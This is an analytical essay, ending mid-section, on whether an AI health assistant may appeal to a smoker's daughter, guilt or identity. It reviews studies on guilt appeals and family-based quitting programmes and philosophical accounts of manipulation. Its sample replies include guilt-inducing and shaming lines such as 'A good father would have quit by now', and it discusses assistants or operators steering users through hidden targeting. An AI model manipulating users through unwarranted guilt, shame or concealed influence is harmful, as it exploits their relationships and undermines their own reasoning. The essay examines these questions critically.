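# When an AI health assistant may appeal to a user's family, guilt or identity

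## The question, and one smoker as an example

AI health assistants are chatbots that answer questions about symptoms, medicines and habits, either as separate products or as part of a general assistant. OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that more than 300 million people a week bring health questions to ChatGPT alone. Some assistants also store details from earlier conversations, so when a user asks about blood pressure, the assistant may already have the names of his children or an admission about how he spent his thirties. Doctors and relatives have long used knowledge like this to persuade people to adopt healthier habits, with mixed results. Whoever writes an assistant's instructions has to decide when it may do the same, and someone else may have to check whether it follows them.

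### A cough, a birthday party and six replies

Take a 46-year-old man who smokes. He is fictional, and so are his daughter and the conversations. He asks a health assistant about a cough. Months earlier, while planning a birthday party, he told the assistant about his daughter Ana, who is eight. In an earlier talk about quitting he said that he wants to keep up with her at football. Both remarks are in the assistant's memory. Suppose the assistant deals properly with the cough, including when he should see a doctor, and then adds one line about smoking. Here are six candidates:

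- (A) "Quitting lowers your risk of lung cancer and heart disease, and it is still worth doing at 46."
- (B) "What would make quitting worth it to you?"
- (C) "You said you want to keep up with Ana at football. Does that still matter here?"
- (D) "You're Ana's father, so you should know that smoke at home harms children."
- (E) "Ana will blame herself if you get ill."
- (F) "A good father would have quit by now."

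Fathers who smoke do think in these terms. *The barriers and facilitators to smoking cessation experienced by women's partners*, a systematic review of interview studies, found that the main motive for quitting was a sense that smoking did not fit with being a good father. In *What Helps and What Hinders the Creation of a Smoke-free Home*, a study of fathers in Scotland, a man called Mark, whose home was already smoke-free, added up the £8 a day he spent on cigarettes, thought of the holiday it would have bought, and called himself "a selfish Dad". But a parent in *I can't stand it…but I do it sometimes* said, "I'm not sorry for smoking". The assistant can't tell from a stored note that a user smokes and has a daughter which of these parents he resembles. Mark already tells himself something like reply F, and the unapologetic parent would probably find it irritating.

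### Sorting the replies

Reply A is the clearest case of persuasion, which *Persuasion or coercion?* (Valenti and Giacco, 2022) describes as convincing a patient through rational arguments. Reply B makes no appeal. The smoker might answer it by talking about Ana or the price of cigarettes.

A relational appeal gives a person's tie to someone else as a reason to act. C, D and E all appeal to the smoker's tie to Ana, but on different grounds. C repeats a reason he had already given, D adds a fact about children's health, and E predicts a child's feelings without evidence.

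E is also a guilt appeal, a message meant to make a person feel that they have wronged or are failing someone, so that they act to put it right. *When guilt works* (Peng, Huang and colleagues, 2023), a meta-analysis of experiments on such messages, splits the mechanism into two steps. The message first gets the reader to notice a gap between his behaviour and his own moral or social standards. He then looks for a way to relieve the guilt, and the message may offer one, such as an apology or a change of habit. People usually feel guiltier when the victim is a friend or relative, which gives E its force. D is harder to classify. A father may well feel guilty on reading it, but the warning can also succeed without guilt if he simply starts smoking outside. "Meant to" is also hard to apply to a chatbot, since in most cases nobody chose the particular sentence. In practice, one has to judge by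 the wording and the instructions the chatbot was given.

An identity appeal ties an action to who the person is or wants to be. F is a very harsh example. Peng and colleagues separate guilt, which attaches to something a person did and could change, from shame, which attaches to stable things such as character. E concerns a harm he can still prevent, whereas F is a judgment of him as a father. The words "by now" in F put the deadline in the past, so he cannot meet it even if he quits tonight. Identity appeals can be much gentler ("you've been a non-smoker for nine days"), and D is slightly one too, since it addresses him as Ana's father.

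A nudge makes one option likelier by changing how a choice looks, without forbidding the other options or changing their price much. *The Effectiveness of Nudging and Its Ethical Implications* gives the examples of a reminder to book a dental check-up and healthy food at eye level in a cafeteria. For the smoker, a nudge might be a call with a stop-smoking service, with tomorrow's date already filled in. People disagree about what counts as a nudge. Tengland (2026), in *Are Health Nudges (Dis)Empowering?*, cites a scoping review in which the most common kind of nudge in public policy, a third of the total, was providing information. That would make reply A a nudge. Tengland prefers a narrower meaning: influence that works mainly through quick, barely conscious thinking, that the person can easily resist, and that aims at the person's own good. By that definition, the six replies are mostly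 not nudges, because each openly gives the smoker a reason or asks him a question. The framing of A might still qualify, since the same facts can be presented as a risk that falls if he quits or one that rises if he doesn't.

The terms "pressure" and "leverage" come from a different literature, on how psychiatric staff get patients to accept treatment. Most of it starts from a ladder by the researchers Szmukler and Appelbaum, with persuasion at the bottom, then interpersonal leverage, then inducements, and threats at the top. In *Voluntary in quotation marks*, Potthoff, Gather and colleagues (2022) use "psychological pressure" for the whole ladder and note the accompanying rule that stronger pressure needs stronger justification. They also interviewed 14 people who had used mental health services in Germany and found that they had experienced leverage mainly from relatives and friends. One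 person's mother said she could not go to work if her child stayed at home alone, because she was afraid the child would self-harm.

Definitions of leverage differ, and the difference matters for software. For Potthoff and colleagues, leverage involves a conditional change in feeling, such as "do this, or I will be worried, or disappointed in you". An assistant has no obvious affection to withdraw. Valenti and Giacco describe leverage as using a patient's emotional dependence on family, carers or staff, which fits E well because E uses Ana's feelings to put pressure on him, not the assistant's. A workable general definition is using something a person depends on or cares about to put pressure on their choice. E and F are both leverage in this sense. C draws on the same relationship as E, but it is a question he can answer with "no", and reasonable people could disagree about whether it still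 puts any pressure on him.

How much a message pressures someone depends on more than its wording. *When Treatment Pressures Become Coercive* describes a hypothetical patient, Alex, whose psychiatrist urges him to stay in hospital, using the same words in two versions of the story. In one, Alex can see a restraint bench and a security guard outside the door, and he gives in. In the other, a friendly nurse has brought him to what looks like an ordinary doctor's room. The paper argues that a proposal becomes coercive when the person has good reason to believe that refusing will leave him worse off. Unlike Alex, the smoker can close the app. But if his insurer ran the assistant, and he had reason to think his premium depended on what he said to it, even reply A would pressure him.

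*Reaching the last mile?* (Marsfeldt, Kasl and colleagues, 2026), a design and legal analysis of a chatbot for stroke survivors, sorts messages similar to the six replies into acceptable nudges and manipulation, which is roughly influence that gets around or distorts a person's reasoning. The manipulation column of its table includes "If you skip exercises, you are failing your family", which more or less combines E and F. The acceptable column includes a message that reminds the patient of his own goal of walking every day and asks if he wants to go now, which is close to C. Nothing in the table is much like D. Design researchers and legal scholars sorted the messages by their own judgement and did not test them on patients.

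### What an assistant adds to the nagging doctor

People have mixed feelings about being nagged to quit smoking. In *'Very brief advice' (VBA) on smoking in family practice*, several patients took a doctor's silence about smoking as a sign of not caring. *Impact of advice to quit smoking on rating of care* (Barton, Wouterlood and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 611 smokers and 275 ex-smokers in Australia. Smokers whose GPs usually or always advised them to quit rated their care higher, but they also expected more stigma from health workers and were 33% less likely to go to the GP when they needed to. A single survey of people recruited through Facebook and Instagram can't show that the advice kept anyone away. Sicker smokers may get more advice and also dread seeing the GP more. Still, a patient can think well of a doctor and avoid her, so advice shouldn't be judged by satisfaction scores alone.

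An assistant changes this old problem in several ways, most obviously through memory. A family doctor may know about Ana too, but the patient can usually guess what the doctor knows and why. The smoker mentioned his daughter to plan a party. OpenAI reports that people with early access to its dedicated health area had more than 70% of their health conversations outside it, and the company now lets users draw on their health information across all their chats. By default, ChatGPT asks permission before it uses connected medical records or Apple Health data. A memory of a birthday party is neither, and what the man agreed to when he mentioned it is a separate question. Lachman (2026) writes in *Is your AI chatbot manipulating you?* that a message built on such details can feel like advice from a thoughtful friend or as if a manipulative stranger had read your diary, and Reply C could feel like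 either.

Constant availability matters because people can only nag so often. Barton's respondents saw a GP about seven times a year on average. An assistant is available every evening, and one that can send notifications need not wait for the smoker to ask. *Designing Persuasive Social Robots for Health Behavior Change* (2026), a review of robots built to improve people's habits, cautions that repeated risk messages or negative feedback may leave users feeling guilty, patronised or demoralised. The concern about repetition doesn't depend on a robot's having a body or face, though it is unclear how far the review's warning applies to text.

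Even a rare mistake by a widely used assistant can reach many people. An aunt who says E at Sunday lunch says it to one man, and the rest of the table can tell her to leave him alone. If ChatGPT said something like E to one in ten thousand of the people who ask it about health in a given week, 30,000 people would get it, including some whose daughters no longer speak to them. Lachman stresses that such messages are private, since a watchdog can look at an advertising campaign but only the user sees a message written for him.

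The last party is the operator, the company or body that builds a product on an AI model and sets its instructions. Relatives have motives of their own too, but the smoker has had decades to learn his aunt's. Lachman imagines an exhausted nurse, behind on her bills, who asks her employer's chatbot whether to take extra shifts at a reduced rate. The chatbot holds everything she has told it about her burnout and her divorce, and Lachman asks who it is working for. In the smoker's case, the operator might be an insurer that saves money if he quits, or a firm that sells nicotine gum. Its interests may match his for a long time, and he has no easy way to notice when they diverge. Marsfeldt and colleagues warn against this sort of conflict, particularly where a chatbot steers patients towards a brand. OpenAI states in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that it intends to optimise replies for the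 user's benefit and not for revenue. It also promises not to target ads with connected health records or with conversations that use them. The smoker has connected no records, so that promise does not cover his remark about football.

### Two positions

One position is that an assistant should not withhold a true reason that the user cares about. The man raised football himself, in a conversation about quitting. If an assistant has this on record and recites statistics about heart disease instead, it is giving him a worse answer than it could because it assumes he can't handle a reminder of his own words. Silence influences him too, since he may go on smoking because nobody reminded him of a reason he had already found. People who hold this view can point to the patients who wanted their doctors to speak up, and to the fathers who, unprompted, gave their children as the reason to stop. The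 position supports C and probably D. It does not support E, which nobody knows to be true, or F, which isn't a factual claim.

The other position holds that a machine has no standing to appeal to a person's family ties. Standing here means roughly the right to raise a matter with someone, which depends on who is speaking as well as on what they say. Ana's mother may tell him that Ana worries about his cough. She shares the child's life and will bear some of the burden if he gets ill, and he can answer her back. The assistant has never met Ana and loses nothing if it is wrong about her. Ana also never agreed to be used to persuade him. On this view, C is objectionable even though it is true, because the assistant lacks the standing to say it. B is fine, and if he then brings up his daughter, the assistant can talk about her with him.

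The first camp will reply that a leaflet in a waiting room has no standing either, and nobody minds if it includes a warning to fathers that smoke harms children. The second camp answers that the leaflet isn't addressed to her personally.

Human professionals disagree about a similar question in their own work. In *Different forms of informal coercion in psychiatry*, some staff said they used their personal relationship with a patient as leverage almost all the time, while others thought it wrong, and some worried that it could turn into blackmail. Both sides can reject E and F, but they disagree about C and D. Proof that reminders like C help people stop smoking would considerably strengthen the case for using them, though someone who thinks the assistant has no business mentioning Ana could accept that proof and still object.

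## Do appeals to guilt, family and identity change health behaviour?

Messages designed to make people feel guilty change behaviour slightly on average, but the few experiments on health topics found no effect. Messages about the harm that smoke does to a baby did better in a large trial with expectant fathers, though it is unclear how much of the benefit came from mentioning the baby. The evidence on identity appeals is limited. None of these studies tested anything quite like reply C, in which a machine repeats a reason the smoker gave months earlier, so predictions about C must rely on studies of messages that only partly resemble it.

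### Guilt appeals in 26 experiments

Peng and colleagues' meta-analysis pools 26 studies with 7,512 participants. It includes only experiments that compared a guilt appeal with a neutral control, a requirement that alone excluded more than a thousand articles. Most studies measured several outcomes, such as how guilty people felt and whether they intended to change, so the analysis covers 127 results. The average effect was g = 0.19 (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.28).

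Hedges' g is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely scores vary within a group. It includes a correction for small samples. A g of zero means the appeal made no difference. With a g of 0.19, a randomly chosen person who saw the appeal will have a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not about 55% of the time, compared with 50% for a g of zero.

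This average overstates how much guilt appeals change behaviour, because it includes their effect on guilt itself. The effect was 0.46 on guilt, 0.29 on intentions and only 0.16 on behaviour. As a rough illustration, if 8 in 100 smokers quit without the message, a standard conversion of 0.16 suggests that about 10 in 100 would quit with it. Two more quitters per hundred would be a worthwhile gain from one sentence, but only if the effect applied to smoking and lasted.

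There is little evidence that guilt appeals change health behaviour, but the question is still open. Only two of the 26 studies in Peng and colleagues' meta-analysis were about health, and their average effect was −0.01. Peng and colleagues describe guilt appeals on health as less effective than the control condition. That is too strong, because the effect is practically zero and two studies are too few to settle much. An earlier meta-analysis by Xu and Guo found moderate effects for health messages, but it covered only attitudes and intentions, not behaviour, and some of the messages were not meant to cause guilt.

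The effect may not last, which matters because a man who quits smoking has to keep it up for months. The 23 studies that measured people immediately found an average effect of 0.21. The two that measured within a week averaged 0.13, and the only study that waited longer found −0.03. Guilt usually passes quickly, so a fading effect would not be surprising, but one study is weak evidence for it. The participants were also rather unlike the 46-year-old with the cough. Their average age was 29, and most of the studies recruited through universities.

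Some kinds of guilt appeal did better than others:

| Type of guilt appeal | Average effect (g) | Studies |
|---|---|---|
| Victim close to the reader | 0.20 | 8 |
| Victim a stranger | 0.15 | 9 |
| Describes the harm without blaming the reader | 0.36 | 14 |
| Blames the reader | 0.08 | 12 |
| Offers a way to make amends | 0.22 | 23 |
| Offers no way to make amends | −0.20 | 3 |

These rows compare different studies rather than different versions of one message, so a gap between two rows may come from another difference between the studies, such as their topic or participants. When Peng and colleagues put these features into a single statistical model that adjusted for the others, the differences for closeness and for making amends were no longer significant.

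The most surprising result is that guilt appeals with a close victim did barely better than those with a stranger. Appeals with a non-human victim, such as the natural environment, did best, at 0.27. Peng and colleagues suggest that a family tie is a poor measure of how close someone feels. Reply E, "Ana will blame herself if you get ill", relies on Ana being his daughter, but the analysis doesn't support the idea that a guilt appeal works better if it mentions Ana by name instead of "children".

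### Why blame can backfire

Guilt appeals that blame the person seem to work less well than ones that don't, with effects of 0.08 and 0.36 respectively. The difference is borderline in the combined model and could still be due to chance, but it agrees with an older analysis by O'Keefe, which found across five studies that guilt appeals persuaded less when they were more explicit. These findings run against the theory that people feel guilty because they think they are responsible for some harm, which predicts that blame should make an appeal work better.

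Part of the explanation may be that people dislike being told off. Psychologists call this reactance, the urge to resist a message that seems to threaten one's freedom to choose. A meta-analysis by Turner and Rains found that guilt appeals had medium-sized effects on both guilt and anger. Someone angry at the sender can reject a message without disputing its facts.

Blaming the reader also gives him something to dispute. Peng and colleagues point out that a person can accept that he caused something and still deny that he is to blame, because he didn't intend it or couldn't have done otherwise. A parent who smokes might reply that he only smokes in the garden, or that he has tried to quit four times. If the message only describes what smoke does to a child's lungs, he has less to deny and can draw the conclusion himself.

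Other people avoid the message instead of getting angry or arguing. This seems most likely when they see no way to put things right, which would fit the −0.20 for appeals that offered no way to make amends. For *Perceptions About Mindfulness and Text Messaging for Smoking Cessation in Vietnam*, Do, Spears and colleagues (2020) held focus groups with 71 male smokers. Among the men who did not intend to quit, the most common reason was that they believed quitting was very hard or almost impossible. If an assistant tells such a man that his smoking hurts his daughter, it gives him a problem he thinks he can't solve, and closing the app is much easier than quitting.

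The obvious remedy is to offer help along with the bad news, such as nicotine replacement or a call with a stop-smoking service, but this can go wrong if the offer becomes a demand. Peng and colleagues describe experiments by Graton and Ric in which people who felt guilty paid more attention to subtle cues about making amends and liked those cues more, but an explicit request could make them feel coerced.

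The meta-analysis by Peng and colleagues provides little evidence for its conclusion that an appeal gets weaker if it stresses that the reader controls the cause of the harm. The averages are 0.18 for appeals that mention a controllable cause and 0.22 for the rest, and the adjusted difference of −0.15 has a standard error of 0.39, more than twice its size. Such an uncertain estimate is not a good reason to stop telling smokers that they can quit.

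### Guilt and shame

Guilt about an act, unlike shame about oneself, comes with an obvious next step. A father who feels guilty about smoking near his daughter can apologise, smoke outside or quit. If he feels ashamed of being a bad father, no single act will fix that feeling, and he may prefer to hide the habit or stop thinking about it. Studies that Peng and colleagues cite linked guilt, but not shame, to a greater likelihood of apologising.

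The meta-analysis did not test shame messages, so it provides only indirect evidence on whether this carries over to persuasion. Appeals that traced the harm to something changeable, such as a particular habit, averaged 0.23, compared with 0.09 for the others, but this difference also stopped being significant in the combined model.

Shame can make people try to change their behaviour. Sequeira, Naughton and colleagues (2024), in *The Systematic Development of a Mobile Phone Delivered Text-Messaging Tobacco Cessation Intervention*, interviewed 23 tobacco users in the Indian state of Goa. One, a 42-year-old man who used smokeless tobacco, said he had tried many times to stop after his wife told him that she and the children felt ashamed when he put it in his mouth in front of people on the road. Her remark may have prompted these attempts, but it evidently wasn't enough to make him stop for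 good, since the study recruited only people who had used tobacco in the past 28 days.

A writer can't fully control which of the two feelings a message causes. Mark, the Scottish father, began by adding up the price of his cigarettes and went on to call himself selfish. The smoker who receives reply E could easily read it as a judgement of him as a father, although it never mentions his character. This is a reason to be cautious with guilt appeals even when they mention only behaviour.

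### Telling smokers about their families

Many smokers say their families are a reason to quit. In the Vietnamese focus groups, both men who intended to quit and men who didn't said they worried about their wives and children, and thought encouragement or complaints from relatives could help. One man wanted messages to frighten smokers and added, "It has to involve family". In Goa, practitioners interviewed by Sequeira and colleagues thought information about the harm to users and their loved ones was the most effective motivator.

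But some of the Vietnamese smokers said they had already heard it all on the radio, on posters and on cigarette packs, and many worried about getting too many messages. Do and colleagues did not send the men any messages, so the men were judging a programme they had to imagine. In Goa, the practitioners all wanted messages that used the person's name and matched his habits, but most of the users preferred generic ones, to protect their privacy. For an assistant that knows Ana's name, this disagreement may matter more than the general enthusiasm for family messages.

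In *Testing Cessation Messages for Cigarette Package Inserts*, Thrasher, Islam and colleagues (2018) asked 1,000 Canadian smokers to choose between leaflets that could go inside a cigarette pack. In one part of the study, each participant saw several sets of four leaflets about pregnancy and babies and picked the most and least motivating in each set. Photographs of a mother and baby, or of both parents with a baby, ranked as the most motivating. Men responded particularly strongly to pictures that included a father.

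This finding gives only limited support for family appeals because the comparison was narrow. The study compared family photographs with a photograph of a pregnant woman and a symbolic figure of one, but not with a leaflet about the smoker's own lungs. The symbolic figure did very badly. More than two in five participants found none of the leaflets in this part motivating, compared with one in five for leaflets about general benefits such as avoiding diabetes. The study also measured which leaflet people chose on a screen, not whether anyone quit.

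*Effectiveness of a video-based smoking cessation intervention* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2020) reports a trial that measured quitting among 1,023 expectant fathers who smoked, recruited at hospitals in the Chinese cities of Guangzhou, Shenzhen and Foshan. All of them got brief advice to quit and a general leaflet. One group also got four one-minute videos over seven weeks about how smoking harms pregnant women, fetuses and newborns. Another got four text messages with similar content, and the control group got nothing more. Six months later, 22.5% of the video group, 14.9% of the text group and 9.2% of the control group had not smoked for a week. The researchers confirmed this with a breath test and counted everyone they lost touch with as a smoker.

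These are large differences for such a cheap programme, especially since about nine in ten of the men were not ready to quit within a month and only one was looking for help with quitting. In this respect they resemble the man who asks an assistant about a cough and gets a comment about smoking.

The trial still can't show that mentioning the baby caused the effect. The control group did not get four messages about the men's own health, so the effect of the topic can't be separated from the effect of hearing from someone every two weeks. Format also made a big difference, as videos beat texts with similar content by 7.6 percentage points, while texts beat the leaflet by only 5.7. A plain-text assistant would probably produce a gain closer to the smaller one, if any. The timing was also unusual, since the men's partners were pregnant and the danger was immediate, whereas Ana is eight.

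Yu, Duan and colleagues (2017), in *mHealth Intervention is Effective in Creating Smoke-Free Homes for Newborns*, report a similar result from Changchun, China. They taught parents of newborns about keeping smoke out of the home, partly by mobile phone. At six months, the odds that a father had stopped smoking were 3.6 times as high as without the programme, though the margin of error was very wide. Both trials gave parents information about a child's health, as reply D does. They offer little support for a sentence like E about how a child will feel.

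Being a parent may also help smokers quit even when no message mentions their children. *Higher nicotine dependence and greater smoking abstinence in parental than non-parental smokers*, an analysis of trials in Hong Kong, found that parents were more dependent on nicotine than other smokers but quit more often. If fathers are already thinking of their children, such a message may add little.

### Bringing relatives in

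Mentioning a smoker's daughter to him is different from getting his family to help him quit. A spouse can keep cigarettes out of the house, remind him to use his nicotine patches and cheer him up on his third day without smoking. Family programmes usually contain much more than a message, so their success doesn't show that family messages work on their own, though people sometimes cite it as evidence that they do.

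Even programmes that involve a smoker's family have a mixed record. Hubbard, Gorely and colleagues (2016), in *A systematic review and narrative summary of family-based smoking cessation interventions*, found eight controlled trials and judged the risk of bias in all of them to be high or unclear on most counts. Only three compared a programme involving a relative with one for the smoker alone, and none of the three found a significant difference for the people they were trying to help. Two of these trials were too small to tell us much. In one, with 64 couples, 72.7% of smokers whose spouses had training were abstinent at the end of treatment, compared with 48.4% of the others, and even that gap was not significant. The third trial had 583 pregnant women, so the fact that it found no significant effect on them is more informative. The programme did seem to help their partners. Late in the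 pregnancy, 15% of the partners who took part were abstinent, compared with 5% under usual care.

One difficulty may be that families are hard to change. *Teamwork for smoking cessation* cites a review by Cochrane, an organisation that summarises medical evidence, which found that partner support had no significant long-term effect on quitting. But most of the trials in that review did not increase partners' support, so they hardly tested whether more support would help. In a 2026 review of programmes for couples and households during pregnancy, *A systematic review of couple- or household-targeted interventions for smoking cessation*, two of the four randomised trials found that more women quit and two found no effect.

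Larger trials with parents have had better results. Chan, Cheung and colleagues (2017), in *Family-Based Smoking Cessation Intervention for Smoking Fathers and Nonsmoking Mothers*, recruited 1,158 families in Hong Kong with a baby or toddler and a father who smoked every day. The programme offered six counselling sessions with a nurse and an optional session for both parents together. After a year, 13.7% of fathers in the programme said they had not smoked in the past week, compared with 8.0% of those who got a leaflet, a booklet and brief advice. The fathers also received a week of free nicotine replacement and some incentives for taking part, according to *Effectiveness of behavior change interventions for smoking cessation*, a review of programmes for expectant and new fathers. Because the two groups' support differed in so many ways, the trial can't show how much the family element contributed.

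Within the programme, 20.2% of the fathers who came to the joint session quit, compared with 12.3% of those who had only individual counselling. The fathers chose whether to come, and those who came with their wives were probably keener to quit than those who didn't, so this comparison doesn't directly test the effect of involving the family.

*Effectiveness of family-based behavioral intervention for smoking cessation in low-income households* (Li, Luk and colleagues, 2025) pooled 12 trials with 2,782 parents. Of the parents in a family programme, 12.5% quit, compared with 7.2% of those without one. Counselling combined with nicotine replacement worked best. Programmes that combined counselling with measurements of the air at home had no statistically significant effect, so showing parents how much smoke their children breathe may have little effect on its own. The control groups typically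 got only brief advice or education, and there were signs that small trials with disappointing results had gone unpublished.

Hubbard and colleagues describe decades of observational research in which smokers were more likely to keep smoking if their partners made remarks such as "smoking is a dirty habit", and less likely to if their partners expressed confidence in them. The cause could run the other way, since partners may criticise more when a smoker doesn't quit. But the pattern gives no reason to expect that criticism from an assistant would work better than criticism from a partner.

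### Protecting other people from infection

Public health campaigns also appeal to people's concern for others when they promote vaccination or hand washing. *Motivational effectiveness of prosocial public health messaging to reduce respiratory infection risk*, a meta-analysis of such campaigns, notes that just advising people to adopt habits like hand washing and distancing does not work, which is one reason to look for a better motive. Vaccination allows a fairly clean comparison between self-interest and concern for others, because a message can stress that the injection protects the patient or that it protects the people around him, and both are true.

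People often respond well to appeals to protect others when they only have to state an intention. In *Stimulating Influenza Vaccination via Prosocial Motives*, a study in eight countries, messages that explained how a flu jab protects others made people more willing to have one, and concern for others accounted for about a third of the effect. But the comparison group saw no message, so the study can't show that protecting others is a more persuasive argument than protecting oneself.

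*Limits of the social-benefit motive among high-risk patients* reports a field experiment that made that comparison and measured actual vaccinations. Most participants were at high risk from flu. The vaccination rate was 8 percentage points higher among those who read about the benefit to themselves than among those who read about the benefit to others. The difference was not statistically significant, so the fair reading is that the appeal to others showed no advantage. The paper adds that people who feel at risk themselves often respond more to their own interest. This could well apply to a smoker with a cough, who may find reply A's plain statement about lung cancer and heart disease more useful than anything about his daughter.

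During the Covid pandemic, researchers tested appeals to family in social media advertisements encouraging vaccination. *Behavioral nudges in social media ads show limited ability* compared the messages "Protect lives in your family", "Protect lives in your community" and "Protect your life". The researchers had predicted that the family message would have the strongest effect across countries. Overall, the advertisements had only a limited ability to encourage vaccination.

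### Identity

The best-known experiments on identity wording are about elections. In 2011 the psychologist Christopher Bryan and colleagues reported that people were more likely to vote if a survey shortly before the election had asked them about being "a voter" rather than about "voting". The idea is that people like to think of themselves as good citizens, and the noun makes voting a way to be one. In 2016 the political scientist Alan Gerber and colleagues tested the wording in a much larger field experiment and found no such effect. Changing one word may sometimes matter, but it would be unwise to count on it for something as hard as giving up nicotine.

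A more relevant clue comes from a systematic review of stop-smoking techniques, which Sequeira and colleagues cite. Three techniques were consistently associated with higher quit rates: asking for a commitment, praising progress, and helping the smoker to build an identity around the new behaviour, for example as an ex-smoker. These are correlations across programmes, and those that work on identity may also be better in other ways. The review found that techniques worked when a person delivered them, but it found only limited evidence that they worked in leaflets or digital media. Sequeira and colleagues left the identity technique out of their own programme because it was hard to put into one-way text messages. An assistant that can hold a conversation might do better, but the evidence for delivery by a person may not apply to it.

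These identity appeals all offer people an identity they can take on or already have, such as voter, ex-smoker or "a non-smoker for nine days". Reply F, "A good father would have quit by now", takes away an identity the man probably thought he had. Success with the first kind would therefore be little evidence that F works. Some fathers do feel that smoking doesn't fit with being a good father, but that doesn't show F would work, because they reached that view themselves and hearing it from an app could have quite a different effect.

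### What to expect from the replies

Of the replies that mention Ana, D has the most evidence behind it, at least for part of its wording. "Smoke at home harms children" is close to the texts that Xia and colleagues sent. The opening, "You're Ana's father, so you should know", differs from those texts and comes close to blaming the user. An assistant could probably drop those words without losing anything.

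Reply C, "You said you want to keep up with Ana at football. Does that still matter here?", avoids most of the features that seem to weaken a guilt appeal. It doesn't blame him, it is about something he can change, and he supplied the reason himself. The meta-analysis also gives C slight support, because asking people to recall or imagine an event had a larger average effect than sending them a message (0.35 compared with 0.19). But those people mostly recalled things they felt guilty about, and the difference did not hold after adjustment. Trials of motivational interviewing, a counselling method that draws out a person's own reasons for change, are probably a better guide to C than any study of guilt.

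A reasonable guess is that C would help a few people a little and make no difference to most. It would probably help more if the assistant then offered nicotine replacement or counselling, since the programmes that Li and colleagues reviewed worked best when they included both. It could also put some people off, because many of the tobacco users in Goa wanted messages without personal details. But the smoker can answer C, and almost all the men in the Vietnamese focus groups thought two-way messages would be more useful. The trials here mostly sent everyone in a group the same prepared text, so they can't show how much a conversation adds.

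F is unlikely to work because it blames him, judges his character and offers no way to make amends. Nobody seems to have tested such a message, and few ethics committees would want to approve the experiment. Some men might try to quit after reading it, as the man in Goa did when his wife said she was ashamed. Others would feel worse and smoke, or stop using the assistant and miss whatever else it could have told them about the cough.

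Reply E is the most likely to look effective in a quick test. It would probably make many fathers feel guilty, and some would say straight afterwards that they meant to quit, since guilt appeals raise intentions in the short run. There is much less reason to expect a lasting change. E names a close relative, which did not clearly help in the experiments, and it gives the father nothing to do about his guilt. Adding a link to a stop-smoking service might fix the second problem. To learn whether E works, an operator should measure how many users have stopped smoking after six months and how many no longer open the app.

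## How to tell a fair emotional appeal from manipulation

Reply E, "Ana will blame herself if you get ill", could be manipulative even if a trial showed that it helped men to quit. Philosophers disagree about what manipulation is, and their accounts classify D, E and F differently. Robert Noggle's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026), lists ten tactics that people commonly call manipulative, including nagging, warning someone that his friends will disapprove, and making him feel guilty about what he wants to do. But making him feel guilty may not be manipulative if what he wants to do is seriously immoral. A father who smokes next to his eight-year-old may be right to feel bad about it.

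An appeal to emotion can be fair. Most smokers learn nothing new from a picture of a diseased lung on a cigarette packet, but the picture still isn't obviously manipulative. Asking a man to imagine himself in his child's place is an ordinary moral argument. Treating every emotional appeal as manipulation would therefore condemn too much, so we need a way to tell which ones are unfair.

### Guilt that doesn't fit the facts

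*Manipulative Actions* (Noggle, 1996) compares beliefs, desires and emotions to levers, each with an ideal setting. Beliefs should be true, and a person should attend to the ones that bear on his decision. Desires should match what he thinks he has most reason to do. Emotions should fit the facts and draw attention to things only as much as they matter. Manipulating someone means trying to move one of these levers away from its ideal setting.

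In one of Noggle's examples, a couple, Jack and Jill, are deciding whose family to visit for the holidays. Jack reminds Jill that her employer may be about to lay people off, because she is easier to bully when she is anxious. The reminder is true and her anxiety is reasonable, but neither has anything to do with the holidays. Vividly describing starving children so that a listener gives their suffering its proper weight also appeals to emotion, but Noggle counts it as moral persuasion.

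Reply D, "You're Ana's father, so you should know that smoke at home harms children", is fair by this standard if the man smokes near Ana, because some guilt about that would fit the facts. If he smokes only outside his office, D is true but irrelevant, a bit like Jack's reminder. The assistant may not know where he smokes, but it could ask.

Reply E is worse because it presents it as certain that Ana will blame herself. Some children do when a parent falls ill, but nobody knows that she will. E also holds the man responsible for a feeling that he and other adults could do a lot to prevent, for instance by telling her it isn't her fault. Reply F, "A good father would have quit by now", judges him as a father because of one addiction. Many good fathers smoke, so the claim is false and the shame it brings is unwarranted.

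It is hard to decide whose view of the facts should count. Noggle chooses the sender's, because he models manipulation on lying. Just as someone who says something false in good faith isn't lying, someone who stirs up guilt he believes is fitting isn't manipulating anyone, though he may be cruel or wrong. An aunt who believes that good fathers quit could therefore say F to her nephew without manipulating him.

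This works badly for a chatbot because it is hard to say how guilty an assistant thinks the smoker ought to feel, or whether it has any view on the matter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two alternatives. Some philosophers, such as Jason Hanna, ask whether the belief or emotion really is faulty, whatever the sender thinks. Marcia Baron still requires intention, but less of it. On her account, someone manipulates if he aims to get his way and is reckless about how he does it. Hanna's standard is more practical for an assistant's rules because a reviewer can compare a sentence with the facts but can't check whether it is sincere.

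### Influence the user can't see

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence, or influence that a person isn't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. This fits a common worry that online services know a great deal about their users and steer them without their noticing.

The smoker can tell from the wording of D, E and F that each is meant to get him to quit, but he may not know why he got that particular sentence. The app may have tried ten versions on other users and kept the one about daughters because it got the most replies, or an insurer may be paying for the reminders. On this account, the gentle reply C could be manipulative if it came from an app that concealed such things, and E would not be if it came from an aunt at lunch. That sounds odd, but it draws attention to how a message was chosen, which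 the other accounts can miss if one looks only at the sentence.

Klenk argues in *(Online) Manipulation* that the definition has an unacceptable consequence. If manipulation must be hidden, it stops being manipulation as soon as the target notices it. Whether someone has manipulated you would then depend on how alert you are, and the natural remedy would be to educate users instead of restraining companies. In one of his cases, a marketing expert named Zaire sees more and more advertisements for baby products as her thirtieth birthday approaches. She knows how the targeting works and why the companies do it, but she still starts to wonder about having children. In the smoker's case, an operator could make E acceptable under this definition by stating on the settings page that the app may mention relatives to motivate him.

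Defenders of the definition can reply that someone who sees the pressure still makes up his own mind. If he could have resisted and didn't, he acted on a bad reason; if he couldn't have resisted, the sender coerced him. On their view, neither case is manipulation. This reply is consistent, but it only changes the name of the complaint against E. Whoever writes the rules would still have to decide whether the assistant may say E.

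### Not caring whether the message gives a reason

On Klenk's own definition, a manipulator picks a method to get someone to do, think or feel something, and disregards whether the method reveals to that person any reasons there may be for doing so. In his later *Rethinking Manipulation*, Klenk calls this disregard indifference instead of carelessness, because "careless" made people think of lazy manipulators, when many are cunning and thorough.

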